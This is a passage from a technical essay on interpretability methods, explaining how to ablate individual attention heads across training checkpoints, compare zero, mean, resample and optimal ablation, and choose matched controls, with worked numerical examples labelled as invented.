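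They also warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model does the task poorly, are generally not meaningful. Their procedure looks for the smallest circuit that preserves 80% of the model's performance, and on the plateau there is very little performance to preserve.

### ΔL as a time series

Since there is more to lose as the loss falls, ΔL tends to grow during the drop even for a head whose role is shrinking. Dividing it by the improvement so far corrects for this:

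share(h, t) = ΔL(h, t) / (L₀ − L(t))

The following numbers are invented, for two heads on the ten-candidate task:

| Progress p | Intact loss | Improvement so far | ΔL, head A | Share, A | ΔL, head B | Share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 87% | 0.03 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 78% | 0.40 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 2.07 | 1.00 | 48% | 1.70 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 13% | 2.20 | 96% |

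Removing head A raises the loss five times as much at p = 0.9 as at onset, yet head A's share has nearly halved. Head A would appear most important in a test at the midpoint and head B in a test at the end, so only the series of checkpoints shows that A came first and B later became more important.

The share is unreliable very close to the plateau. At p = 0.02 the model has improved by only 0.046 nats, so 0.02 nats of general damage would appear as a share of 43%. Shares above 100% mean that the ablation has harmed something besides the new ability. Because ablation has so little improvement to undo on the plateau, a series of ΔL values shows when the loss began to depend on a head, but not when the head became ready.

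Testing a series of checkpoints is better for ruling heads out than testing only the final one. In a six-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that developed in the second half of training and was not an induction head. Ablating it had much the same effect as reversing the transition, for reasons they could not explain. A test at the final checkpoint alone would have suggested that this head might have started the transition. The series shows that it did not, because the transition was over before the head developed. Scheduled changes to the training settings belong on the same plot, since they can also bend the curves. Olsson and colleagues reduced the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights, at step 4,750, and this caused a visible kink in one of their measurements.

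The series should cover every head, including those that look unimportant at the end. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) chose a head from the finished 160-million-parameter model and traced it backwards. The head gave 0.9% of its attention to the relevant word at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. At step 3,000, its output in the tracked direction was still only about a fifth of its final size. Such a trace gives a detailed history of a head that is still important at the end of training, but it would miss a head like (3,1) in Pythia-14M, which mattered early and then lost its influence.

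## Removing one head: where to cut and what to put in its place

A series of loss increases is only as reliable as the ablation used to measure each one. The experimenter has to choose where in the computation to remove the head and what to replace it with, and either choice can change which head ranks first.

### Cutting before the output projection

Most code doesn't compute the head outputs o₁, o₂ and so on separately. It stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies that by the output matrix, or output projection, in a single step. Each head has its own slice of the long vector. Zeroing a head's slice removes only that head, but this has to happen before the multiplication, which mixes the heads' results together.

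Two heads that each produce a single number are enough to show this. Say head 1 produces 2, head 2 produces 1, and the residual stream holds two numbers per position. The projection turns each unit from head 1 into (1, 3) and each unit from head 2 into (4, 1):

o₁ = 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6)

o₂ = 1 × (4, 1) = (4, 1)

o₁ + o₂ = (6, 7)

Zeroing head 1's number before the projection leaves (4, 1), which is head 2's output. Zeroing the first number after the projection instead leaves (0, 7). This removes 2 of the 8 units head 1 wrote and 4 of the 5 units head 2 wrote, so an ablation labelled "head 1" has mostly damaged head 2.

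The mistake is easy to make because the code runs without an error. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each head produces 64 numbers, so 768 numbers enter the projection and 768 leave it, and a slice for "head 3" seems to exist on both sides.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing existing code and measured its effect on the results. In the copying task, GPT-2 small is given four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to predict the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word, once with the wrong cut and once with the right one. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no head. Two lists of five heads drawn at random from 144 would also share none about 84% of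 the time, so the wrong cut ranked heads about as well as a random ordering would.

The two estimates for a head differed by only 0.067 nats on average, so the wrong numbers would have looked plausible. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

A misplaced cut damages every head in the layer a little, so it tends to increase the loss by a similar amount whichever head it was meant to remove. This could explain the three nearly equal increases in Sahasrabudhe's table, as could general damage to the later layers. His public code should show which cut he used.

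### Tests that catch a misplaced cut

Huang's code runs three short tests on a small model before each experiment. The first checks that the ablation zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input and no other. The second checks that the output returns exactly to normal after the ablation ends. The third deliberately makes the wrong cut and checks that the predictions change while the projection's input stays the same, a pattern that can be used to recognise the error.

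Because the attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, subtraction provides another test of the cut. The intact output minus the output with head 1 zeroed should equal head 1's own output, which is (2, 6) in the two-head example. The right cut gives (6, 7) − (4, 1) = (2, 6), while the wrong cut gives (6, 7) − (0, 7) = (6, 0).

Removing every head is a weaker check. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ablates heads cumulatively in several different orders, and all the orders must give the same result once no heads are left. This would reveal a head that the code skipped. It would usually miss a misplaced cut, because zeroing every slice after the projection also removes the layer's entire output. The only difference is a constant that some models add during the projection.

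An alternative is to zero the head's block of the output weights, as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) does. This has the same effect as zeroing the head's slice and makes it harder to cut in the wrong place.

### How much of the head to remove

Even when the cut is in the right place, ablation methods can differ in how much of a head's effect they remove. The simplest method, full ablation, sets the head's output to zero at every position and lets everything downstream change in response.

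Olsson and colleagues held later attention patterns fixed with a method they call pattern-preserving ablation. They first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head zeroed and forced all the heads to use the recorded attention patterns. Zeroing the head could still change what later heads copied, but not where they attended.

This separates the two heads of an induction circuit, which full ablation cannot do. If the induction head's attention stays on B anyway, it can copy B without the previous-token head's help. For a pattern A B … A in an idealised circuit, one would expect these loss increases:

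| Cut | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | Large | Large |
| Whole output, later attention patterns fixed | Near zero | Large |
| Output at B's position only | Large | Near zero |
| Output at the second A only | Near zero | Large |

Pattern-preserving ablation alone could miss the head that carries a selector. That head might bring the selector to a position where a later head uses it as a query to find the right information elsewhere in the input. Its whole effect would then be on later attention, which this ablation holds fixed. Running the ablation both with and without fixed patterns takes little extra compute, since the intact model's patterns need recording only once for each checkpoint and set of inputs.

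*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) used both versions to study a transition in language-model training and found similar results, so the heads it ablated probably did not act mainly by redirecting later heads.

A narrower cut changes only where the head attends. Gopalani and colleagues did this by forcing heads to attend evenly to all positions. In two large language models, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* compares zeroing whole heads with blocking only their induction attention pattern. If blocking the pattern hurts performance as much as zeroing the head, the head's contribution probably depends on that pattern rather than on anything else it attends to.

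Disrupting a head's attention doesn't necessarily remove the information it carries. A head that attends evenly to 20 positions still gives 5% of its weight to the selector, and a later layer could amplify that signal. The names of ablation methods can obscure this. "Mean ablation" usually means replacing a head's output with its average, but *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the term for setting the head's attention scores to their mean. This makes attention even, so the head still outputs a blend of the current input. In the same paper, "zero ablation" sets the scores to minus infinity. If every score is minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero, and the result depends on how the code handles that case.

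Ablating a head at a single position tests where the information travels. In Sahasrabudhe's task, zeroing L0H3 only at the second separator, where the model predicts the target's first character, would test whether the model depends on the head's output there. Zeroing it only at the selector's second character would test whether the head does something useful earlier, such as combining the two characters.

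The first position deserves an exception from ablation. Many models place the same start marker there in every input, and heads may attend to it when nothing else is relevant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, do not ablate a head's output at this position, because that output is the same for every input and so carries no information about the input.

### What each replacement removes

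To compare replacements, it helps to split a head's output into two parts, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, do:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here a(x) is the head's output at some position on input x, μ is its average over many inputs, and δ(x) is the difference between the two. Only δ(x) can carry information about this input to later layers.

| Ablation | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
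| Zero | 0 | Removes both μ and δ(x) |
| Mean | μ | Removes δ(x) and keeps μ |
| Resample | μ + δ(x′) | Keeps μ and swaps δ(x) for the value from a random input x′ |

Zero and mean ablation can rank the same heads in opposite ways. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers, plus and minus, by adding up a score. Its probability for plus is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so positive scores favour plus and negative scores favour minus. The score is the sum of three head outputs and a fixed offset of −4:

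- Head A outputs 4 on every input.
- Head B outputs 2 when the right answer is plus and −2 when it is minus.
- Head C outputs 1 when the right answer is plus and −1 when it is minus.

The intact score is 3 or −3, always on the correct side, and the loss is 0.05 nats. The loss increases from ablating each head are:

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
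| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

With head A zeroed, nothing cancels the offset of −4. The score becomes −1 when the answer is plus and −7 when it is minus, so the model always outputs minus. Zero ablation therefore ranks A first. Mean ablation ranks A last, because A's output is always 4 and replacing it with its average changes nothing.

Both results are correct. The model does depend on the 4 from head A, but head A can't route information because its output is the same for every input. In a search for the head that carries a selector, the zero-ablation ranking would point to head A, the only head that certainly doesn't carry one.

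Resampling head B or C raises the loss more than averaging it does, because resampling supplies false information. Half the time, the new output of head B comes from an input with the opposite answer, and that output outweighs head C's. The effect grows with the number of candidates. For example, suppose a fully trained ten-candidate model gives 99% of its probability to the target the selector picks and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. If a single head carries the selector, resampling that head supplies a wrong selector nine times out of ten, and the average loss is 6.1 nats, far above the plateau of 2.30.

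### Unfamiliar inputs and normalisation

Sahasrabudhe's caution about zeroing applies to head A. If the head always outputs something close to 4, training has not shaped how later layers respond to a 0 from it. Researchers call such a value off-distribution, and the damage it causes is weak evidence about what information the head carried.

A head's average output is often a more typical value than zero, but not always. Head B outputs 2 or −2, so it never outputs its average, 0. Li and Janson point out that the average is the best constant replacement if the rest of the model responds linearly to the head and the error is a squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, and Li and Janson note that the average can be an arbitrarily poor choice in that case.

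Resampling inserts a value that the head produced on a different input. The resulting combination of head outputs may still be one that doesn't normally occur, for instance if one head now indicates the third selector while another indicates the seventh.

Normalisation layers spread the damage further. Transformers usually rescale the residual vector before each layer, which in simplified form means dividing it by its length. If the residual vector is (6, 8), its length is 10 and the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8). If one head supplied the whole 6, zeroing that head leaves (0, 8), and the next layer receives (0, 1). The second number has grown by 25%, even though the ablation left the 8 unchanged.

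Zeroing a head is especially likely to shorten the residual vector if the head has a large constant output. Mean ablation keeps the constant but can also shorten the vector, because outputs that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Of the three methods, resampling is the most likely to preserve a typical length.

### Which average to use

The average has to come from the same checkpoint as the model being tested, because a head's average output changes during training and later layers adjust to it. Suppose head A's output was 2 at mid-transition, balanced by an offset of −2, and reached 4 only later. Inserting the final average of 4 into the mid-transition model would shift every score by 2 and raise the loss by 0.11 nats, more than the 0.08 nats from removing head C, which does carry information.

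The choice of inputs to average over matters just as much, because mean ablation preserves whatever those inputs have in common. In Sahasrabudhe's task, averaging a head's output over all inputs removes its information about both the base string B and the selector z. Averaging over the K selectors separately for each base string removes only the information that depends on z. The replacement still contains information about B, so Li and Janson would call this a partial ablation. It answers the narrower question of what the z-dependent information contributes, which is the right question here.

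A head may produce very different outputs at the separator and at the third character of B, so each position needs its own average. This is simple when every input has the same format. Li and Janson worked with sentences of different lengths, so they had to pool the later positions. Otherwise the average at the last position of the longest sentence would have come from that sentence alone, and substituting it there would not have removed any information.

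They averaged over 20,000 inputs. If the inputs are independent, the random error in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 38% of the head's typical variation with seven inputs and 0.7% with 20,000. Generating inputs for an algorithmic task takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to use a small sample.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the model's performance. Deletion removes information that the head carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading or inconsistent information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or respond in ways that training never shaped. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needed the head's information.

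Optimal ablation aims to reduce spoofing by replacing the head's output with the constant that does the least damage, measured by how far the predictions move from the intact model's. The constant is found by gradient descent, starting from the head's average output. Provably, no other replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average.

A method that picks its replacements at random can't do less expected damage than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over the possible constants. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they can't do less damage than the best one either. All of these methods remove all the information about the input from the head's output, so any damage beyond the optimal amount must come from spoofing.

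The method is practical for small models. In a model the size of Sahasrabudhe's, each head outputs 32 numbers at each position, so only 32 numbers per position need tuning. Covering 16 heads at 20 checkpoints means solving 320 small optimisation problems.

Tuning the constant needs some care during a transition, when the intact model still makes many mistakes. If ΔL is measured against the correct answers, as it is here, a constant tuned to minimise the loss can also correct errors that had nothing to do with the head, and ΔL may even turn negative. Li and Janson's measure avoids negative values because it compares predictions with the intact model's, and no ablated model can be closer to those than the intact model itself. With either measure, the constant should be tuned on one set of inputs and tested on another.

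Optimal ablation also hides a model's dependence on a head's constant output. For head A in the example, the best constant is 4, and replacing the head's output with it does not increase the loss. This result is correct for a study of routing, but it would mislead someone who wants to delete the head to save computation.

### How much the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and its 12 MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two, as in the example about John, Mary and the store.

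They also ran counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the names in the sentence are changed. They expected this to cause less spoofing than the other earlier methods because most of the sentence stays the same, so they used it as a benchmark.

| Ablation | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
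|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, optimal ablation removed just as much information as zeroing but did about 89% less damage. It did 67% less damage than mean ablation, so even the gentler of the two usual methods greatly overstated how much the information mattered.

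The rank correlations are weaker evidence because they depend on counterfactual ablation giving the right order. But mean and resample ablation were about equally close to that order, and zero ablation was clearly further from it.

The disagreement can be even larger for a single head. In a small experiment from May 2026 on Gemma 2 2B, Google's language model, zeroing one head cut the activity of an induction-like feature by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its average raised the activity by 7%. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of more specific signals.

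Zero ablation alone would have made it look as though one head clearly drove one feature. Removing another head reduced a different feature's activity by about 30% under both methods, so the methods disagreed only for some head-feature pairs. The experiment covered one layer of one model and measured a feature's activity, not the loss.

In other cases, the methods give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads that mattered most for grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages, a difference well within the variation between samples. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested how GPT-2 small recalls facts, and the first MLP block ranked highest with zeros, averages and swapped values. The methods can therefore rank the same component first even when they give different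 estimates of the size of its effect.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that such disagreements often arise because researchers are testing different questions. They list six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the positions to ablate, and whether to cut a component's whole output or only its connection to one later component. Each of the seven earlier studies they surveyed used a different combination.

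Researchers retested a known circuit for the name-completion task by keeping the circuit and ablating the rest of the model. The original study had found that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. In the retest, the score ranged from below zero to above 100% depending on the method. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and the scores from averaging kept rising as more sentences were included. These tests ablate most of a model at once, so the distortions are probably larger than for a single head.

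Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one connection, from the input to the attention head, only for the token positions, which are the same for every input.

Zeroing this connection destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, but not under resampling, which changes nothing that matters. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all based on resampling, seemed to make mistakes when scored against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three scored perfectly against the resampling circuit.

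Algorithmic tasks usually have a fixed format, so their heads may carry a lot of information that never varies. For example, a head might signal that the model has reached the second separator and should start writing a target. Zeroing that head could severely hurt performance, even though the head plays no part in selecting among the K targets. Miller and colleagues' advice for the name task applies directly here. They recommend zeros for including the mechanism that makes the model write a target at all, and averages for finding the mechanism that selects which target it writes.

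### The case for zeros

Park and colleagues studied attention heads that become active when language models receive extra training in mathematical reasoning. They chose zeros as the replacement because they wanted to know what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely.

In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, researchers tried mean ablation on two groups of five heads, one from the reasoning model's circuit and the other from the circuit of the model it was built on. Both ablations lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, so the method barely distinguished the groups. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding a suitable average, since their prompts differed widely in length, content and stage of reasoning.

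In their main experiment, which zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads, the groups did differ on the same benchmark. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base-model heads. But this larger difference is not necessarily more accurate. It could come from the groups' constant outputs, which only zeroing removes, and the pilot's finding that both groups matter about equally for these problems could be correct. Park and colleagues treat a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

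Their practical argument for zeroing is sound for open-ended text, where there is no natural set of inputs to average over. It is much weaker for a small algorithmic task, where the experimenter can generate thousands of inputs with the same format. Zeroing also requires no data and no decisions about averages, so it is a good first pass over many checkpoints, provided that a second method confirms any head it singles out.

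### Choosing a replacement and reading disagreement

Mean ablation is the best default for finding the head that routes a particular piece of information. The head's average output should come from the same checkpoint and be computed separately for each position, over a large, stated set of inputs that vary in that information. Zero and resample ablation are also worth running, because comparing all three results is more informative than looking at any one.

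| Zero | Mean | Resample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The model depends on the part of the output that varies with the input |
| Large | Small | Small | The model depends on the constant part, or zeroing caused general damage |
| Small | Small | Large | The model can manage without the head, but wrong information from it is misleading |
| Small | Large | Any | The average is itself a harmful value |

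The last pattern can arise when a head's output is near zero on most inputs and large on a few. Its mean output then differs from its actual output on almost every input, while zero is usually close. Optimal ablation can help here, since a small loss increase under the best constant would show that the information the head carries matters little.

The third pattern often means that the same information also reaches the output another way. That makes the head unlikely to be the only carrier, but it doesn't make the head irrelevant. Even the first pattern doesn't show which information the head carries, unless the average isolates that information.

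A good test of this approach would be to repeat Sahasrabudhe's mid-transition ablations at K = 20, where L0H3 stood out most, with averages taken separately for each base string. If the effect of ablating each of the other three heads dropped to near zero and the effect for L0H3 stayed at several tenths of a nat, the case for L0H3 would be much stronger. If all four effects stayed near 1 nat, the selector would probably depend on all four heads.

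## Comparing one head's loss increase with the others'

To tell whether a head is special, we need to compare the loss increase from ablating it with how much the model's loss has fallen since the plateau, and with the increases from ablating other heads instead. An increase of 0.90 nats could undo nearly all of the model's improvement since the plateau or only a small part of it, and ablating another head might increase the loss just as much.

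### Accuracy hides damage

Accuracy measures only how often the right answer is the model's top choice, however narrowly. Suppose a model choosing among ten candidates gives the right one a probability of 0.60, and ablating a head cuts this to 0.15, leaving about 0.094 for each of the other nine. The right answer is still the top choice, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises by 1.39 nats.

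Huang found that GPT-2 small was 99.5% accurate on the four-word copying task, with an average log-probability of −0.83 nats, or a typical probability of about 0.44. It could lose a lot of confidence before its accuracy changed. On sums of two numbers up to 20, its accuracy was 0%, so no ablation could lower it, but its average log-probability of −7.44 nats could still rise or fall. The loss is the negative log-probability, so ΔL can measure an ablation's effect on both tasks.

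A model choosing among ten candidates is also near the accuracy floor while on its plateau. It gets about one answer in ten right by guessing, so ablating the selector can't lower its accuracy much further.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports an ablation of five heads in OLMoE, a language model with about a billion active parameters. The heads attend to the wrong name in the name-completion task. Ablating them left accuracy at about 59%, but the average gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, fell from 3.95 to 0.95. These gaps correspond to odds in favour of the right name of about 52 to 1 before ablation and 2.6 to 1 after.

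### Splitting the loss

Loss has a weakness of its own, which is that it lumps different kinds of failure together. In Sahasrabudhe's task, a model has to narrow the answer down to the K targets that go with the base string and then use the selector to choose one of them. The loss on each example splits exactly into these two parts:

loss = −ln P(candidates) − ln P(right target, given the candidates)

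P(candidates) is the total probability on all K targets. On the plateau the first part is close to zero and the second is close to ln K. The following invented example with K = 10 shows why the split is useful:

| Head removed | P(right target) | P(candidates) | Loss from finding the candidates | Loss from choosing among them | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
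| P | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 2.81 |
| Q | 0.06 | 0.096 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 2.81 |

Both ablations have a ΔL of 2.30 nats, but only head P plausibly carries the selector. Without head P, the model can no longer identify which candidate the selector picks. Ablating head Q leaves the choice among candidates as accurate as before but moves most of the probability to strings that aren't candidates. Computing the split requires the model's probability for each of the K targets. This takes K evaluations per example instead of the one needed for the ordinary loss, which is still little compute for a model this small.

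### Dividing by what the model had to lose

The share ΔL(h, t) / (L₀ − L(t)), which made one head comparable across checkpoints, is also needed to compare heads across training runs. Suppose two runs with a plateau at 2.30 nats are tested at step 1,600. The first has a loss of 1.70, and ablating its leading head adds 0.60. The second has a loss of 0.30, and ablating its leading head adds 0.80. The raw increase is larger in the second run, but that model had improved by 2.00 nats, so the head's share is 40%. The first model had improved by only 0.60 nats, so its head's share is 100%.

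A share near 0 means that the model keeps its improvement without the head, either because the head plays no part in it or because other heads can compensate for its removal. A share near 1 means that the loss returns to its plateau, as one would expect if the model lost only the new information. The shares need not add up to 1, because several heads can each have a share near 1. Both heads of an induction circuit would, for example, since each is useless without the other.

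A share above 1 means that the ablation also did other damage. All four first-layer heads in Sahasrabudhe's trained models had shares above 1. The split loss can show what kind of damage occurred. If its first part rises, the model has become worse at finding the candidates, and if its second part goes above ln K, the model is confidently choosing wrong ones.

Dividing by the improvement can't change the ranking of heads at a single checkpoint, because every head has the same denominator. Ablating a head's neighbours too is necessary to find out whether it stands out from them.

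### Choosing the comparison

The simplest comparison, with every other head in the model, doesn't separate a head's own effect from that of its layer. Sahasrabudhe's first-layer heads all had far larger effects in mid-transition than his second-layer heads, so any of them would stand out against the model as a whole. A matched control removes this difference by ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers.

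Heads within a layer can also differ in the length of their output vectors. Removing a head with a longer output vector disturbs the residual stream more, whatever information the vector carries. *ObserverBench* (2026) accounts for this with control heads. From 784 heads in a language model, it takes the 32 that attend most to the target value relative to a distractor, mean-ablates each one, and selects eight. It pairs each of the eight with a control head from the same layer that has similar output length and attention, chosen without regard to the effect of ablating it. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer much more than removing the controls.

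Removing all the heads of a layer together gives the maximum loss increase. If that raises the loss by 2.0 nats, and removing any single head raises it by 1.8 or 1.9, each single ablation is already close to the maximum. Small differences between the single-head increases are then weak evidence of which head does what.

Measuring the loss on an unrelated task shows how much of the damage from ablating a head is general. In Sahasrabudhe's model, finding the candidates can substitute for an unrelated task, because the model learns to do it before the transition. Ablating a head that carries only the selector should not change that part of the loss.

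### Huang's controls

Huang combined random heads, layer-matched heads and a second task in one experiment on GPT-2 small. Before ablating anything, Huang generated 200 copying examples and divided them into halves. Huang used the first half to choose the five heads with the largest effects out of 144, and the second half only to measure those five. They were heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11.

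Measuring on fresh data matters because the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. If 16 heads all have a true effect of 0.10 nats, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest measured effect will average about 0.19, almost twice the true effect. The same head will average 0.10 when measured again on new examples.

For the random control, Huang drew 1,000 sets of five heads from the whole model. The layer-matched control was another 1,000 sets, each with three of the other nine heads in layer 0 and one other head from each of layers 1 and 11. Each set's score is the average of five single-head effects that Huang had already measured, so the controls needed no further ablations and the experiment never removed five heads at once.

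| Heads | Average effect on held-out examples (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval over examples) |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (5th to 95th percentile) |

None of the 1,000 sets in either control did as well as the selected heads. Huang computes the p-value as (k + 1) / (1,000 + 1), where k is the number of control sets that do at least as well. Here k is 0, so the p-value is about 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 draws can give.

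The p-value would have been low even if the selected heads had only slightly larger effects than the others. The ranking of the 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the top five on one half were bound to rank near the top on the other and have a larger average effect than nearly every random set. The size of the difference is better evidence, since the selected heads had eight times the average effect of the layer-matched sets.

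To test whether the five heads matter for copying in particular, Huang also ablated them on the sums and subtracted the loss increase there from the increase on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). About two-thirds of the loss increase on copying, 0.27 of the 0.41 nats, therefore also appeared on the sums, which are unrelated to copying. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Ablating the five heads still increased the loss on copying more than either control did.

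The same procedure did find a task-specific effect in DistilGPT2, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). In GPT-2 small, general disruption could account for much of what the first comparison found. But the sums are not an ideal second task because GPT-2 small can't do them, so the ablations had no arithmetic ability to damage and could only move probability among wrong answers.

### Controls that do damage themselves

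A matched control is informative only if removing it leaves the model mostly intact. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped the heads of several language models by how well the weights of earlier heads line up with those of later ones. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained all five of the main induction heads. Mean-ablating this group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. Ablating random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

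In GPT-Neo-125M, the comparison can't single out one group of heads because almost any large ablation ruins copying. Removing the group that contained the model's induction heads destroyed 101.3% of the copying ability, but removing layer-matched controls destroyed 97.1%, and removing controls of the same size from any layer destroyed 63.5%. Wang reports this result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

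In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and more than half the heads in 17 layers, so those layers don't have enough other heads for a matched control. Wang filled the gaps with 222 heads from the group itself, and ablating the resulting controls destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability. Ablating controls drawn only from outside the group, without matching layers, destroyed 2.9%, compared with 97.1% for the group. *Thought Anchors* (2025) has the same problem when it ablates 512 heads of a reasoning model, because the selected heads are the majority in some late layers.

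The first layer is where controls are most often too destructive. Xu compared each selected group of five heads with ten random groups from the same layers. Some of the results were:

| Model, task and selected heads | Change in accuracy (points) | Controls, mean ± standard deviation | Ratio of effects | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, names: heads attending to the right name | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
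| Pythia 1B, names: heads attending to the wrong name | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 1B, names: heads attending to the wrong name | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMo 1B, next in a sequence: first-layer heads | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

In the last row, the task was to continue sequences such as days of the week, and all five selected heads were in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing five other first-layer heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Xu concludes that same-layer controls are not a precise baseline there. This applies to Sahasrabudhe's ablations too, since L0H3 and the three heads closest to it in loss increase are all in the first layer.

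The ratio that Xu reports is a poor summary when ablating the controls has almost no effect, because small changes in a near-zero denominator change the ratio greatly. The OLMoE result is nearly five times as specific as the Pythia result by ratio, but slightly weaker when measured in standard deviations. The ratio is even less reliable when it comes from a single control draw. For OLMo's name heads, the first draw happened to improve accuracy by 5 points and Xu described the ratio as infinite, but with ten draws it fell to 4.8.

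### Four heads in a layer

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and Huang's layer-matched control could draw on 10,164 sets, but Sahasrabudhe's model has only four heads per layer. Suppose a researcher predicts, before any ablation, that the head attending most to the selector will have the largest ΔL in its layer. If attention had nothing to do with the effect, each of the four heads would be equally likely to come first, so a correct prediction has a p-value of 1/4, the lowest possible within that layer. Without a prediction, the ranking is not evidence, because one of the four heads always comes first.

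More test inputs don't help, since they only measure the same four heads more precisely. More control draws don't help either, although they can make the p-value misleadingly small. With one head selected, the layer has just three possible controls. If all three have smaller effects, 1,000 random draws will only repeat the same three comparisons a few hundred times each. None will match the selected head's effect, so Huang's formula will give a p-value of 0.001.

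Ranking also discards the margin. A head that leads clearly, as L0H3 did at K = 20, gets the same 1/4 as one that barely leads. A test that uses the margin has to assume a distribution for the effects of ordinary heads and estimate its spread from three examples.

Training more models from independent initial weights overcomes this limit. A prediction that has a 1/4 chance of success in each model succeeds in three out of three by luck about 1.6% of the time, and in five out of five about 0.1% of the time. The prediction doesn't have to succeed in every model, since at least six successes in ten would happen by luck about 2% of the time, though at least five would happen about 8% of the time.

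### Variation between inputs and between seeds

Huang's interval of 0.353 to 0.474 comes from resampling the test examples, so it describes how much the average would change with other examples. It doesn't cover variation from training GPT-2 small again.

The uncertainty across seeds can be much larger than the uncertainty across test inputs. Suppose a head's ΔL is 0.90 nats in one model, with a 95% interval of 0.87 to 0.93 from 10,000 test inputs. Five models trained from different seeds give 0.90, 0.35, 1.20, 0.60 and 0.95 for the corresponding head. Their average is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.33, and the 95% interval for the average over seeds is 0.39 to 1.21. Using a million inputs would shrink the first interval to about a tenth of its width but leave the second about as wide as before.

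The first interval is the right one for a claim about one saved model, but a claim about how transformers learn a task requires the second, computed at checkpoints where the models have made equal progress.

### Finding the corresponding head

Averaging a head's loss increase over seeds requires matching heads between models. Head numbers can't be used for this, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, and random initialisation makes a given role equally likely to develop in any of the layer's heads.

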